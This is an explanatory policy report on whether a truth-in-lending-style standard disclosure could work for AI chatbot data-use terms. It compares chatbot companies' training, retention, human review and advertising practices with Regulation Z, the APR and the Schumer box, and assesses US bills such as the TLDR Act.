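# Truth-in-lending style disclosure for AI terms of service: would prominent display of data-use terms work?

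## What do AI companies' terms let them do with users' data?

US truth-in-lending law requires lenders to tell borrowers what a loan will cost, in a fixed and conspicuous format, before they commit. A similar rule for AI would require companies that offer the public chatbots and other AI products to state, in a short standard form, whether they train AI models on what people type, how long they keep it, who can read it and how to opt out. No single bill or paper defines the idea, and versions of it differ. The case for it starts from the observation that companies already publish many of these facts, but mostly where few users will see them.

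### Where the facts are

A chatbot's terms of service are a contract that the company writes and the user must accept in full to use the product. In a separate privacy policy, the company states what personal data it collects and what it does with that data. Help pages cover practical matters such as how to delete a chat, and the controls themselves are in the settings.

None of these alone is enough to work out what happens to a conversation. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tried to work it out for six US companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). They started with each company's main privacy policy as it stood in May 2025 and followed its links. They also opened a new account with each chatbot to collect the policies a new user would see. They coded the resulting 28 documents by hand, mostly against principles in California's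 consumer privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's coding.

For nearly every company, the researchers found practices that were disclosed on a subsidiary page but left out of the main policy. They had to consult six documents for OpenAI, four of them FAQ pages. Amazon's written policies did not mention using chats to train AI, and the researchers learned of it from a notice inside the chatbot. They found the policies hard to piece together as professionals and thought it might be "practically impossible" for consumers.

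### What can happen to one conversation

A man who uploads a hospital letter and asks a chatbot what it means presumably expects at least that the letter will go to computers belonging to the company or its suppliers. It has to go there because those computers run the model, the program that produces the answer.

The company then stores the exchange, partly so that the user can return to it. The retention period, or how long a company keeps a conversation, varied widely among the six companies. Google kept chats with its Gemini chatbot for 18 months unless the user chose 3 or 36 months. Meta said only that it would keep information for as long as it needed it for its products, to meet legal obligations, or to protect its own or others' interests. King and colleagues classed Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely, and judged that all six companies kept at least some chats indefinitely,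 mainly for safety investigations and quality checks.

Chatbots can also use details from stored chats to personalise later answers. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all offered this, and Microsoft and OpenAI had it on by default. If the user asks next spring about travel insurance, the hospital letter might influence the answer.

*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) gives the fullest account of the later stages. It compares five chatbots: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Grok (from xAI, which also owns the social network X) and the Chinese service DeepSeek. Christakis read the companies' policies, terms, help pages and settings screens, which he captured between 1 and 23 February 2026, but did not audit what the companies do. Companies revise these pages often, so his findings apply to that month and need checking for any later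 one.

Software scans conversations for signs of abuse. Anthropic could keep a conversation flagged by these scans for up to two years, and the numerical score attached to it for up to seven. It also reserved the right to use flagged conversations to improve its safety systems, even if the user had refused to let the company train on their chats.

A flag can lead to human review, in which a company's staff or contractors read a user's conversations. All five companies reserved the right to do this for purposes such as investigating misuse or improving the product. Users typically can't find out whether their own chats were selected. Google separated chats from the user's account before review, then kept the reviewed copies for up to three years, even if the user deleted everything they could see. This separation offers limited protection when the text itself identifies someone, such as a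 hospital letter with a name at the top. King and colleagues cite reporting in which contractors who reviewed chats for Meta said they routinely saw identifying information. The reporters identified at least one person from the material.

Training on chats means using people's conversations to develop or improve AI models. The default, the setting that applies if the user does nothing, matters most here. With an opt-in, the company uses the data only if the person agrees, while with an opt-out it uses the data unless the person refuses. King and colleagues concluded that all six US companies trained on consumer chats by default, and Christakis concluded the same about his five. The evidence is weaker for one company in each group. For Amazon, it is that single notice in its chatbot, which covered the use of interactions to "develop, and improve" its services, including AI models. DeepSeek's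 policy allowed training and mentioned a right to opt out, but Christakis could not find a clear explanation of the default or of where to change the setting.

Business customers mostly get the opposite arrangement. King and colleagues found that companies typically exclude their data from training unless the customer opts in.

The table gives the position that Christakis recorded as of 23 February 2026.

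| Service | Training on chats by default | Effect of switching training off | Retention of reviewed or flagged chats | Ads in the chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, on free and paid consumer plans | Chat history stays | No separate period clearly disclosed | US test on the two cheapest tiers |
| Gemini | Generally yes, while "Keep Activity" is on | New chats no longer saved to history | Reviewed chats up to 3 years | None |
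| Claude | Yes, since September 2025 | No stated loss of features; retention drops from 5 years to 30 days | Flagged chats up to 2 years | None |
| Grok | Yes | User keeps access | No separate period disclosed | None disclosed |
| DeepSeek | Policy allows it; default unclear | Unclear | No clear period | None disclosed |

Saying only "you can opt out" can mislead, because opting out may affect more than training, as the third column shows. At OpenAI, opting out had almost no drawback, since the user kept his chat history and lost nothing else. At Google, one control governed both saving chats and using them to improve its models, so a user who wanted to return to last week's conversation had a reason to leave it on. Anthropic could keep data in its back-end systems for up to five years with the training switch on, and for 30 days with it off. Deleting a conversation overrode the longer period,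 but a user who thought the switch affected only training would not have realized that it also changed how long the company kept his data.

Users may not realize that rating an answer can override their opt-out. ChatGPT and Grok both let users mark an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Christakis found that at both companies, a single click on either button allowed the company to train on the whole conversation, even if the user had opted out for his entire account.

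Opting out also keeps only new chats out of future training, and it cannot reliably remove what a model has already learned from earlier ones. The temporary or incognito modes of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok keep a chat out of both history and training, but the company still holds a copy for a while, up to 72 hours at Google and about 30 days at OpenAI.

Advertising is the newest use. On 9 February 2026 OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for logged-in adults in the United States on its Free and Go plans. It promised that ads would not influence answers and that advertisers would get only aggregate figures on how their ads performed. But personalised ads were on by default, which let OpenAI choose ads using past chats and stored memories as well as the current conversation. OpenAI kept ads away from health and other sensitive topics, but Christakis found no equally explicit promise to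 keep sensitive information out of advertising profiles altogether. Google stated that it did not use Gemini conversations to show ads. Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads but left itself room to revisit the decision.

Finally, a company may share conversations with its suppliers or its other products. All five companies promised in some form not to sell personal data, and Christakis considers those promises genuine. The promises do not cover the suppliers a chatbot company needs, such as cloud hosts, customer-support systems and outside reviewers. These firms generally work under contract and on the company's instructions, and some, such as safety auditors, are there to protect users. But the companies rarely disclosed which suppliers could read a chat in plain text. Gemini could also pass data to other Google products such as Maps, which then handled it under Google's general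 privacy policy. King and colleagues found that Meta and Microsoft also used data from their other products to train AI, including posts and photo captions at Meta and interactions with ads at Microsoft.

### What the contract allows

The companies changed their terms and products between these two studies. When King and colleagues collected their documents, Anthropic trained on chats only if the user had opted in; by the end of September 2025, it trained on them unless the user opted out. In January 2026, X's new terms of service extended its licence over users' content to cover prompts and outputs. ChatGPT began showing ads in February 2026.

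Terms of service commonly let companies do this. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) is the first large survey of these contracts. Newman and Sawicki combined a venture-capital firm's list of the 50 most visited generative AI websites with a law firm's list of products its clients wanted to track. Their assistants downloaded the terms for 100 products between January and May 2025. Newman and Sawicki dropped 14, mostly because the company relied on privately negotiated documents or the product was cloud infrastructure, and analysed the other 86. At least two assistants coded each contract, and Newman and Sawicki settled the disagreements.

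Equitable Growth, a research centre that helped fund the work, reports in its summary *Terms and conditions for generative AI users outline a new legal framework* that the provider could change the terms without the user's consent in 96% of the contracts. In 88%, only the provider had that power. In 42%, the provider had no duty to inform users of changes in any meaningful way. The summary gives the sample as 100 contracts, which is the number before exclusions.

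A one-time disclosure that is accurate when a person signs up can be wrong a few months later, and in roughly two out of five contracts the provider does not have to make sure the person finds out.

The rest of the survey concerns copyright, which overlaps with data use. To answer a user, a company needs some permission to copy what they submit. Newman and Sawicki found an explicit licence in 73 of the 86 contracts, and many of these allowed much more than answering requires. Of the 73 licences, 71.2% let the provider pass its rights on to others by transfer, sublicence or both; 52.1% were irrevocable and 45.2% were perpetual. According to Equitable Growth, 30.1% allowed use for any business purpose and another 13.7% set no limit on purpose. Paying users sometimes get better terms. The provider Luma, for example, took a broad licence over what its free users submitted, but only the right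 to "use, host, and store" paying users' material for certain purposes.

A licence of this kind limits what a company may do with copyrighted material, but it is not evidence of what the company actually does. A typical short prompt is also too slight for copyright to protect. A company's terms can conflict with its privacy settings. Grok's users on X could switch off training in their settings, but the terms that took effect in January 2026 gave X a licence to use their prompts and the resulting outputs "for any purpose", which Christakis reads as including the training of AI models. He thinks the licence appears to undercut the opt-out, a possible conflict that users could not discover from the settings alone.

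### What users see when they choose

The companies discussed so far are well known and have lawyers and help centres. Smaller ones may disclose less. In August 2026, Cybernews, a cybersecurity news and research outlet, published a ranking of 500 AI companies in 36 countries, for which its researchers read every company's privacy policy. Compare the Cloud's *Two Thirds of AI Companies Won't Tell You Whether They Train* reports that 63% of these companies did not clearly disclose whether they trained on user data; 42% did not address the subject and 21% were too vague to be informative. Nine percent never mentioned data retention, and 56% gave no usable retention period. Larger companies had clearer policies.

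The ranking deserves less weight than the academic studies. Compare the Cloud does not explain how Cybernews chose the 500 companies or how its reviewers distinguished vague policies from clear ones. Reviewers who read only the privacy policy will also miss facts on help pages, as King and colleagues found with the largest companies. Brandsit's *Most AI companies do not explain how they use data* reports that Cybernews concedes its method cannot verify what companies do. Still, the ranking suggests two different problems. Some companies have not published the facts anywhere obvious, while the big chatbot companies have published many of them in places that are easy to miss.

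It is uncertain how accurate users' beliefs are. Christakis found no large, nationally representative study of what people think happens to a chat after they send it. As some evidence of what people would accept, he cites a Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 US adults, in which 45% thought chatbot companies should never store health information and fewer than 29% accepted its use for training.

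Both companies that let a rating override an opt-out disclosed this publicly, but xAI did so on a help page, not on the screen where users opt out. OpenAI labelled its training switch "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues regard as an attempt to make people feel guilty about refusing. Google gave the bluntest warning, asking Gemini users not to enter "any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". Christakis treats this as the benchmark for an interface warning, but he takes it from Google's online privacy hub for Gemini, a page users have to open.

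Anthropic did show users the training choice without making them look for it. Existing users saw the switch when they accepted the new terms in September 2025, and new users see it when they sign up. But the switch was already on, and the link between training and the five-year retention period was easy to miss. The display also wouldn't have helped someone choose between Claude and another chatbot. Privacy policies have no standard format, so that person would have to compare differently worded pages from each company before typing a first question.

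## How does truth-in-lending disclosure work?

Congress passed the Truth in Lending Act in May 1968 as the first title of the Consumer Credit Protection Act. It covers credit for personal, family or household purposes. The Act sets the main duties, and a much longer set of rules, Regulation Z, gives the details. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, wrote Regulation Z, which took effect in July 1969. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a newer agency, now administers most of it. The Act and Regulation Z control how lenders must state their charges but, for the most part, do not limit how much they may charge.

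### What lenders did before 1968

In the 1960s, several lenders could quote a borrower "6%" for loans that cost very different amounts. Senator William Proxmire (1967), in his speech *The Truth-in-Lending Bill*, described five common ways of obscuring the price. Some lenders quoted no rate at all, only a down payment and a monthly sum. "Add-on" lenders charged interest on the full original amount for the whole term, even though the borrower was paying down the debt every month. "Discount" lenders did the same but deducted the interest up front, so a customer who borrowed $100 received $94. Small-loan companies and shops often quoted a monthly rate, such as 1½% instead of 18% a year. Lenders could also charge part of the price as fees for credit checks or paperwork and leave those fees out of the rate.

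Proxmire wanted credit to have a "unit price", like milk by the quart or gasoline by the gallon.

*The Long History of "Truth in Lending"* (Fleming, 2018) traces the dispute over how lenders should state the price of a loan back to the 1910s. Morris Plan banks, which lent small sums to workers, advertised a rate of 6%. On a typical $100 loan, the bank deducted $6 in interest and a $2 fee, and the borrower received $92. Because he repaid the bank over the year, he had the use of only $46 on average, so the $8 came to a rate of over 17%. Critics called the 6% misleading. The banks replied that the fee was not interest, and commercial bankers later argued that a borrower could never learn from a percentage how many dollars he would pay.

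By the 1960s nearly everyone in the dispute over the truth-in-lending bill accepted that lenders should disclose the cost of credit, and most lenders wanted to disclose it in dollars. Senator Wallace Bennett, the bill's main opponent, asked several experts to work out the annual rate on a $20 battery sold with a $2 finance charge. Their answers ranged from 118.9% to 129.5%. Congress eventually required lenders to disclose both the dollar figure and an annual rate, and set the method for calculating the rate in law.

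Senator Paul Douglas, who introduced the first version in 1960, mainly wanted to prevent deception and discourage excessive borrowing. The Act as passed puts more weight on competition. Its stated aim is to help consumers compare lenders' terms and to keep them from borrowing without knowing the cost. Congress also left state caps on interest rates in place. Fleming shows that disclosure became the main control on the price of most loans only after a 1978 Supreme Court decision and a 1980 federal statute weakened those caps.

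### Three defined quantities

The finance charge is the cost of the credit in dollars. It includes interest, service charges, loan fees, credit-report fees and most other charges that the lender imposes as a condition of the loan. It excludes charges that a cash buyer would also pay. This broad definition stops a lender from advertising a low rate and collecting the rest in fees, but it has gaps. On loans secured by real estate, for example, the finance charge omits title insurance, appraisals and credit reports.

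The amount financed is roughly the credit the borrower gets to use. If a lender deducts a $20 loan fee from a $1,000 loan, the amount financed is $980 and the $20 is part of the finance charge.

The annual percentage rate (APR) combines these two amounts with the timing of the payments. It expresses the yearly cost of a loan, including certain fees, as one percentage. Suppose a lender offers $1,000 at 6% add-on interest, repaid over a year. The interest is $60, so the borrower owes $1,060 in 12 monthly payments of $88.33. The method in the CFPB's *Appendix J to Part 1026* amounts to finding the monthly rate *i* at which the payments are together worth exactly $1,000 on the day of the loan:

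1,000 = 88.33/(1 + *i*) + 88.33/(1 + *i*)² + … + 88.33/(1 + *i*)¹²

No simple formula gives *i*, so a computer tries values until the two sides match. They match at about 0.908% a month. Multiplying by 12 gives an APR of about 10.9%.

Following the debt month by month shows where the extra comes from. In the first month the borrower owes $1,000 and the charge is $9.08. The other $79.25 of his payment reduces the debt to $920.75, so the second month's charge is only $8.36, and by the last month it is about 80 cents. The charges add up to $60, but over the year he has owed only about $550 on average, and $60 is 10.9% of $550. (Proxmire, using the cruder assumption that the average debt is half the loan, put the rate on the same loan at slightly less than 12%.)

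The table applies the calculation to four loans that a lender in 1967 could have described as "6%".

| Type of "6%" loan | Cash received | Repayment | Finance charge | APR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest and principal due together after a year | $1,000 | One payment of $1,060 | $60 | 6.0% |
| Add-on | $1,000 | 12 payments of $88.33 | $60 | 10.9% |
| Discount | $940 | 12 payments of $83.33 | $60 | 11.6% |
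| Add-on, with a $20 fee deducted from the loan | $980 | 12 payments of $88.33 | $80 | 14.7% |

The first three loans have the same finance charge but different APRs, because the APR also accounts for how much of the lender's money the borrower has and for how long.

The APR is still a convention. Compounding the monthly rate instead of multiplying it by 12 would be just as defensible, and would give about 11.5% for the add-on loan. To compare loans, borrowers need every lender to use the same method. The Act allows a disclosed APR to be off by an eighth of a percentage point, so the add-on lender could not state a rate much below 10.8%.

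### Format, timing and model forms

Regulation Z also controls where these numbers go. For an ordinary loan with a fixed repayment schedule, the CFPB's *§ 1026.17 General disclosure requirements* requires the lender to group the disclosures together, separate them from other material and leave out unrelated information. A box around the disclosures is enough to separate them. The terms "finance charge" and "annual percentage rate" must stand out more than any other disclosure except the lender's name. For most of these loans, the disclosures have no minimum type size and can go on the back of a document.

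The lender must use the official terms and explain them briefly. *§ 1026.18 Content of disclosures*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, suggests describing the APR as "the cost of your credit as a yearly rate" and the finance charge as "the dollar amount the credit will cost you." The borrower in the example would see those two figures, the amount financed, the payment schedule, the total of payments and, where they apply, items such as late fees.

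Borrowers must receive the disclosures in writing, in a form they can keep, before the contract binds them. For most loans, the rule does not say how long before, so a lender can hand over the disclosures with the contract, when a car buyer, for example, has already chosen the car and is ready to sign. The disclosures must reflect the terms that legally bind both sides at the outset.

The regulator publishes model forms to reduce the risk that lenders get the disclosures wrong. Lenders don't have to use them, but one that uses the right form counts as having complied with the disclosure rules, except for the numbers, which it must still calculate correctly. It can delete items the law does not require or rearrange the form, as long as the result is still clear and in a meaningful order.

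### Advertising, cancellation and enforcement

The rules cover advertising, so they reach borrowers before they approach a lender. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.24 Advertising*, a lender can advertise specific terms only if it will actually offer them. Stating certain details also triggers further disclosure. For loans with a fixed schedule, Bankers Compliance's *Advertising*, a guide for lenders, lists these details as the down payment, the number of payments or length of the loan, the amount of any payment, and the amount of any finance charge. A lender that advertises "only $88.33 a month" must therefore also give the APR and the repayment terms. It can avoid the extra disclosure by leaving out the payment amount.

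Borrowers can also cancel some loans secured by their home, though not a mortgage used to buy it. According to Aaron Hall's *The Truth in Lending Act*, a law firm's guide, they generally have three business days to cancel after the loan closes or the required disclosures arrive, whichever is later. If the lender never delivers the most important disclosures, the right to cancel can last up to three years. A borrower who cancels returns the money, and the lender gives up any interest and its claim on the house.

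Banking regulators enforce the Act against banks, while the CFPB and the Federal Trade Commission cover many other lenders. If an agency finds that a lender understated the APR or finance charge, it can make the lender adjust the account so that the borrower pays no more than the disclosed cost.

Borrowers can sue as well. The U.S. Code's *§ 1640. Civil liability* lets them recover their actual losses, their legal costs and, for many violations, a further sum set by the statute. For a credit card not secured by a home, that sum is normally twice the finance charge, subject to a minimum of $500 and a maximum of $5,000. In a class action, the statutory sum for the whole group is capped at $1 million or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. A lender can escape liability if it corrects an error within 60 days of discovering it and before the borrower complains in writing or sues. It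 can also escape liability by showing that an error was unintentional and happened despite reasonable precautions, a defence that covers calculation and printing errors but not misreadings of the law.

Private suits started on the day Regulation Z took effect. Fleming recounts how the Harlem Consumer Protection Union sent someone to a furniture store on 125th Street to buy a television on credit. The store gave the credit charge in dollars but no APR, and a lawyer sued. Violations soon became a useful defence for poorer borrowers whose creditors sued them. A borrower might have had a better moral complaint, such as a television that did not work, but proving it took evidence, while a missing APR was visible on the loan papers. Lenders found the rules hard to follow, the suits multiplied, and in 1980 Congress simplified the Act.

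### Later forms: the Schumer box and the mortgage disclosures

At first, a credit card issuer could wait to disclose its terms until just before the first transaction, after the customer had applied for and received the card. A 1988 law required earlier disclosure. Under the new rules, issuers had to give most of the information in a prescribed table with mailed offers and with application forms left out for the public (Federal Reserve notice, held by the National Consumer Law Center, 2019). People call this table the Schumer box, after Charles Schumer, the New York congressman who promoted it.

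Regulators have revised the disclosure table several times because a table can meet the legal requirements and still be easy to overlook. The Federal Reserve's *Truth in Lending* (2000) required 18-point type for the purchase APR. A revision in the Federal Register (2009) set new rules on type size, boldface and placement. The CFPB's *§ 1026.60 Credit and charge card applications and solicitations* now requires at least 16-point type for the purchase APR and bold type for key rates and fees, and it limits the table to information the rule requires or permits.

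Under the current rule, a card issuer that takes applications online can show the table automatically, put it on the same page as the application, or link to it. If the issuer only links to the table, applicants must not be able to bypass the disclosures before submitting the form. But the issuer does not have to make them scroll to the end or confirm that they have read anything.

Mortgage disclosures had a different problem. Borrowers received overlapping forms under the Truth in Lending Act and a second law on the costs of completing a property purchase. Congress told the CFPB to combine them, and since October 2015 most mortgage borrowers have received a Loan Estimate and a Closing Disclosure instead. Lenders must send the Loan Estimate within three business days of an application, and borrowers must receive the Closing Disclosure at least three business days before they become bound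 by the loan. The Loan Estimate arrives early enough for borrowers to compare it with another lender's offer, and they can later check the Closing Disclosure against it for changes.

Regulators have not always made the APR the most prominent term. On private student loans, it must be less conspicuous than the finance charge, the interest rate and the notice of the right to cancel. How much any of these designs changed borrowers' behavior is a separate empirical question.

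### Which parts carry over to data

A data-use summary is a short, standardised statement of what a company does with people's data. The format rules in truth-in-lending law would carry over to it with little change. A rule could make every chatbot company list the same items in the same order, in a box containing nothing else. A regulator could publish a model form and protect companies that use it properly. Under a counterpart to the advertising rule, a company that advertised its chatbot as "private", or promised never to sell personal data, could have to show the summary alongside the claim.

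AI disclosure would need new definitions, and the finance charge shows why they matter. Morris Plan banks could advertise 6% because they decided what counted as interest. An AI company that decides what counts as training has similar freedom. Some companies can still train on flagged or rated chats after a user has opted out, so the definition would need to settle whether the box should say "no training" for that user.

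Data-use terms have no equivalent of the APR. The APR combines sums of money on known dates into one rate, but no calculation can combine a 30-day retention period, the chance that a contractor will read a chat, and a default that permits training. One service might delete chats after a month but train on them, while another keeps them for five years but never trains on them. A novelist worried about an unpublished manuscript might reasonably choose the second, and someone asking about an abortion might reasonably choose the first.

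The harm from keeping user data is also harder to predict than the price of a loan. A lender knows on the first day what the borrower will owe if he pays on time. An AI company can state its retention period, but it cannot tell a user how keeping his hospital letter will affect him. Most people may suffer no harm, but a few could lose a job or a marriage.

The timing of truth-in-lending disclosure only partly suits AI terms of service. The borrower with the $1,000 loan commits himself once and knows how much he is borrowing. A chatbot user accepts the terms at sign-up, before he knows what he will type, and might upload the hospital letter a year later. A company could show a summary at sign-up on a screen that the user cannot bypass, a method found in the online rule for credit cards, but that would not help him remember the summary when the letter arrives.

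Credit cards are a closer match than fixed loans, because a card is also an ongoing relationship whose terms can change. Card issuers can generally change a rate later, but they must follow rules on notice, and the Act limits rate increases on money already borrowed. For data, the equivalent would be notice of new terms and some protection for chats the company already holds. Many of the AI contracts that Newman and Sawicki surveyed did not even require meaningful notice, so a data-use summary could be accurate at sign-up and still bind the company to very little.

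The right to cancel a loan is a worse fit for AI data use, because a borrower can return $1,000 but a company cannot reliably remove a conversation from a model already trained on it. A cancellation period for data would work only if the company kept new chats out of training until the period ended.

Competition may also be weaker among chatbots than among lenders. A thousand dollars from one lender buys the same things as a thousand dollars from another, so a borrower can choose on price. Chatbots differ in quality and features, and a user may have years of saved conversations with one of them. Comparing data terms is also useful only if they differ between services. The big chatbots mostly share the same training default, though they differ more in retention and in what a user loses by opting out.

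Enforcement would be easy when a company omits the summary of its data-use terms, but hard when the summary is false. Anyone can see that a sign-up page has no summary, just as a lawyer can see that a loan contract has no APR. A court could award fixed sums for the omission, although the Truth in Lending Act's formula of twice the finance charge wouldn't work for a free product. An examiner can check an APR in minutes with the loan contract and a calculator, but checking that a company deletes chats after 30 days, as promised, requires access to its servers.

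## Which US laws and bills would require similar disclosure of data use?

No US law requires chatbot companies to give users a short, standard summary of what happens to their chats. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against misleading claims, but companies still mostly choose which facts to publish and where. The TLDR Act, a bill in Congress, would make larger online companies summarise their terms of service. Connecticut has enacted two narrower rules. Since July 2026, it has required privacy notices to state whether a company uses personal data to train large language models, the type of AI that runs chatbots. Since October 2026, it has required companies that sell large AI services by subscription to get the customer's written acceptance of the key terms.

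In *Luján, Cassidy, Trahan Reintroduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Legislation to Increase Online Transparency*, Senator Ben Ray Luján's office describes the TLDR Act's summary as a "nutrition label-style" table. Neither the press release nor the bill mentions lending law. In one way the food label is the better comparison, because it lists salt, sugar and fat separately and, like data-use terms, has no single figure equivalent to the APR. Lending law is a better model for timing, because a lender must disclose the cost before the borrower commits. Consumer Reports comes closer to that model in a set of principles that covers both price and data use. Under these principles, companies should tell users about all fees before they open an account, and about commercial uses of their data when they interact with the product. Banks already give customers a standard table of data-sharing practices, which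 follows a federal model form.

"Transparency" in AI legislation often means something other than telling users how a company will use their data. *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) uses the word for duties to tell people that they are talking to an AI. MultiState's *AI Training Data Disclosure Requirements Gain Momentum Nationwide* describes bills in New York and Washington that would make developers publish documentation about their training datasets, including whether they contain personal information. California requires data brokers to disclose whether they shared or sold a consumer's data to a generative AI developer, according to MultiState's *State AI Data Privacy Laws Tackle Training Data Disclosure in 2025*. These rules could help researchers and regulators, but they would not tell a man who gives a chatbot his hospital letter what the company does with it. *The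 Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that data transparency policies often fall short of their aims, and it also makes the comparison with nutrition facts.

### What the FTC can already do

The FTC enforces a general ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices and can apply it to chatbots without a separate AI law. If a company promised never to train on chats and then trained on them, the case would be simple. Leaving out a fact can also be deceptive if it would mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decision.

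In 2024 the FTC warned that it "may be" unfair or deceptive for a company to start using consumers' data for AI training and tell them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms of service or privacy policy. Mondaq's *AI Disclosure Risk* quotes this warning but goes further, telling companies that they are "in violation" if they promised not to share data without consent and now send chat transcripts to an outside AI provider. That is probably good advice, but the FTC was interpreting existing law and would still have to prove its case against a particular company.

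The warning also helps users only when a company changes its practices. A new chatbot company could launch with a clause in the middle of a long privacy policy that reserves the right to train on chats, and this wouldn't break any earlier promise.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on the accuracy of AI systems. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) reports that the proposal would let AI companies shape what consumers expect through clear and conspicuous disclosures about a system's objectives, but would not let them bury disclaimers in terms of service. The proposal concerns what a system is designed to do and sets no rule about users' chats. But if the FTC applied the same reasoning to data, a company that advertised its chatbot as "private" could not defend the claim by pointing to a clause deep in its contract.

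Even a very active FTC would not produce a standardised disclosure through enforcement, because it brings cases one at a time, after the fact. It also usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice unless the company broke a specific rule. Honest companies could keep describing the same practice in different words.

### The TLDR Act

Senators Bill Cassidy and Ben Ray Luján introduced the *Terms-of-service Labeling, Design, and Readability Act* (2025), or TLDR Act, on 10 March 2025, after an earlier version failed to pass. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

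The sponsors argue that people do not read terms of service and should not have to. Senator Luján's office cites an estimate that the average American would need 76 working days to read the agreements of the technology companies they use.

The bill would give the FTC 360 days to write rules requiring a short summary of the terms of service, a diagram showing where users' data goes, and a version of the full terms that software can read. The rules would cover any commercial website or online service except small businesses, as federal law defines them, so they would apply to large online shops as well as to ChatGPT and Gemini. Many small AI companies would be exempt, even though Cybernews found that larger companies had clearer policies.

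The summary would have to be truthful and accessible to people with disabilities or low literacy. The FTC could require tables and icons, and companies could adapt the layout to a phone or a laptop. A company would have to list its data breaches from the past three years and say how long the full terms take to read. It would also have to name the categories of "sensitive information" it processes, and separate what the service needs for its basic functions from what it needs for extra or future features. Sensitive information includes health and financial details, precise location, and the content of communications. The hospital letter clearly qualifies. An ordinary chat probably does too, although the bill's drafters may have been thinking of messages between people.

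The table compares the bill with what a chatbot user might want to know.

| What a user might want to know | What the TLDR Act would require |
|---|---|
| Whether the company trains on chats | Not listed by name; "future feature development" might cover it |
| Retention period | Not listed |
| Human review | Not listed |
| How to refuse | Directions for deleting sensitive information or stopping its use, if the company offers deletion |
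| Who else receives the data | Diagram covering affiliates and third parties, but "third parties" excludes service providers |
| Rights over what the user submits | Summary of any licence or sale of the user's content |
| Whether the terms have changed | Past versions and a log of changes |

Three of the facts that matter most for a chatbot are missing from the bill's list. The FTC could add them, but only "if that information is included in the terms of service". King and colleagues often found such facts in privacy policies and help pages instead. The bill does not define "terms of service", so a company could argue that its privacy policy is a separate document that the FTC has no power to make it summarise. The FTC could reasonably reply that much of the bill's list concerns data, but naming both documents in the bill would avoid the dispute.

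Service providers would be excluded. An outside contractor who reads chats to check their quality would usually count as one, so the diagram might not show him.

A bigger weakness is that the bill does not require the company to show the summary or diagram at sign-up. The summary goes at the top of its permanent terms of service page, with the diagram immediately below, so someone who accepts the terms without opening them would never see the summary. The Schumer box, by contrast, comes with the credit card offer itself.

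The machine-readable version could make up for some of this. Companies would have to attach standard electronic tags to the listed items wherever they appear in the full terms. A consumer group could then write a program that collects these items from the terms of 50 chatbots, publishes a comparison, and checks for changes every night. The comparison would help people who never open a terms page, as long as they see it somewhere else. But it could only cover the items on the list, so it would have the same gaps as the table.

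The bill also states that the duty to publish a summary creates no new contractual obligation. If a company wrongly said in its summary that it deleted chats after 30 days, a user probably could not sue for breach of contract based on the summary alone. The user would have to rely on the full terms or a regulator. Truth-in-lending disclosures, by contrast, must match the binding terms.

The bill would give regulators stronger enforcement powers than they have now. The FTC could treat a violation as a breach of a rule on unfair or deceptive practices, which could expose a company to fines for a first violation. A state attorney general could sue for damages or restitution on behalf of residents if the violation affected or threatened at least 1,000 of them, but could not start a case while the FTC was suing the same company over the same violation. The bill gives users no right to sue over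 a missing or defective summary, although private suits were a large part of how truth-in-lending law was enforced in its first decade.

Representative Lori Trahan, who leads the TLDR Act effort in the House, objects that companies force users to "agree to everything or lose access entirely." The bill would leave that choice in place. A user who learned from the summary that a company keeps chats for five years would still have to accept the terms or go elsewhere.

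### Bills that require consent or ban certain uses

Other bills would change the choice people have about their data. Senators Peter Welch and Luján introduced the AI CONSENT Act in March 2024. It would have required companies to get a person's express informed consent before using personally identifiable information to train an AI system, according to the *AI CONSENT Act One Pager* (2024) from Senator Welch's office. This would have reversed the default that King and colleagues found at all six companies they studied. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

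The AI CONSENT Act would also have required disclosure, because people cannot give informed consent to something they do not know about. The FTC would have set standards for telling people that a company wanted to use their data for training. Companies would have had to ask for consent separately from their terms of service, and could not have refused service to people who said no. The option to refuse would have had to be at least as prominent as the option to agree. Users would have seen the most important fact, that a company wanted to train on their data, when they could act on it, which the TLDR Act does not guarantee.

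The bill was also narrower than the TLDR Act because it covered only training, so a company could have kept a chat for years or shown it to a contractor without asking. Its scope also depended heavily on the meaning of "personally identifiable." A company might remove the name from a hospital letter and argue that the rest no longer identified anyone. The sponsors evidently saw this problem, since the bill required the FTC to study how well such techniques still work now that AI has improved.

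A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would let people sue companies that use their personal data or copyrighted work for AI without consent. The National Law Review reports that people could join class actions "regardless of any agreement to the contrary." Many online contracts make users give up that right. The TLDR Act would require a company to mention such a waiver in its summary, while the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would make the waiver unenforceable. The article called the bill's passage uncertain, despite support from both parties.

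The People-First Chatbot bill relies even less on disclosure. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) published a model version for states in January 2026. It is based on the premise that chatbots are products and that companies should be responsible for the harm their chatbots cause, just as the maker of a faulty airbag would be. It covers all users, including adults. In a press release, EPIC says the model bill also prevents companies from exploiting chats for targeted advertising and limits how they use personal data.

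The *People-First Chatbot Act*, a federal bill dated 9 July 2026, opens with prohibitions. A chatbot provider could use what the user types to shape its answers. It could use other personal data to do so only if this was necessary to carry out the user's express request and the user had affirmatively consented. Google, for example, could not personalise an answer with a user's search history just because a setting allowed it by default. The bill would also stop a provider from processing a user's chat log to decide whether to show an advertisement, which appears to rule out the kind of targeting OpenAI has tested in ChatGPT.

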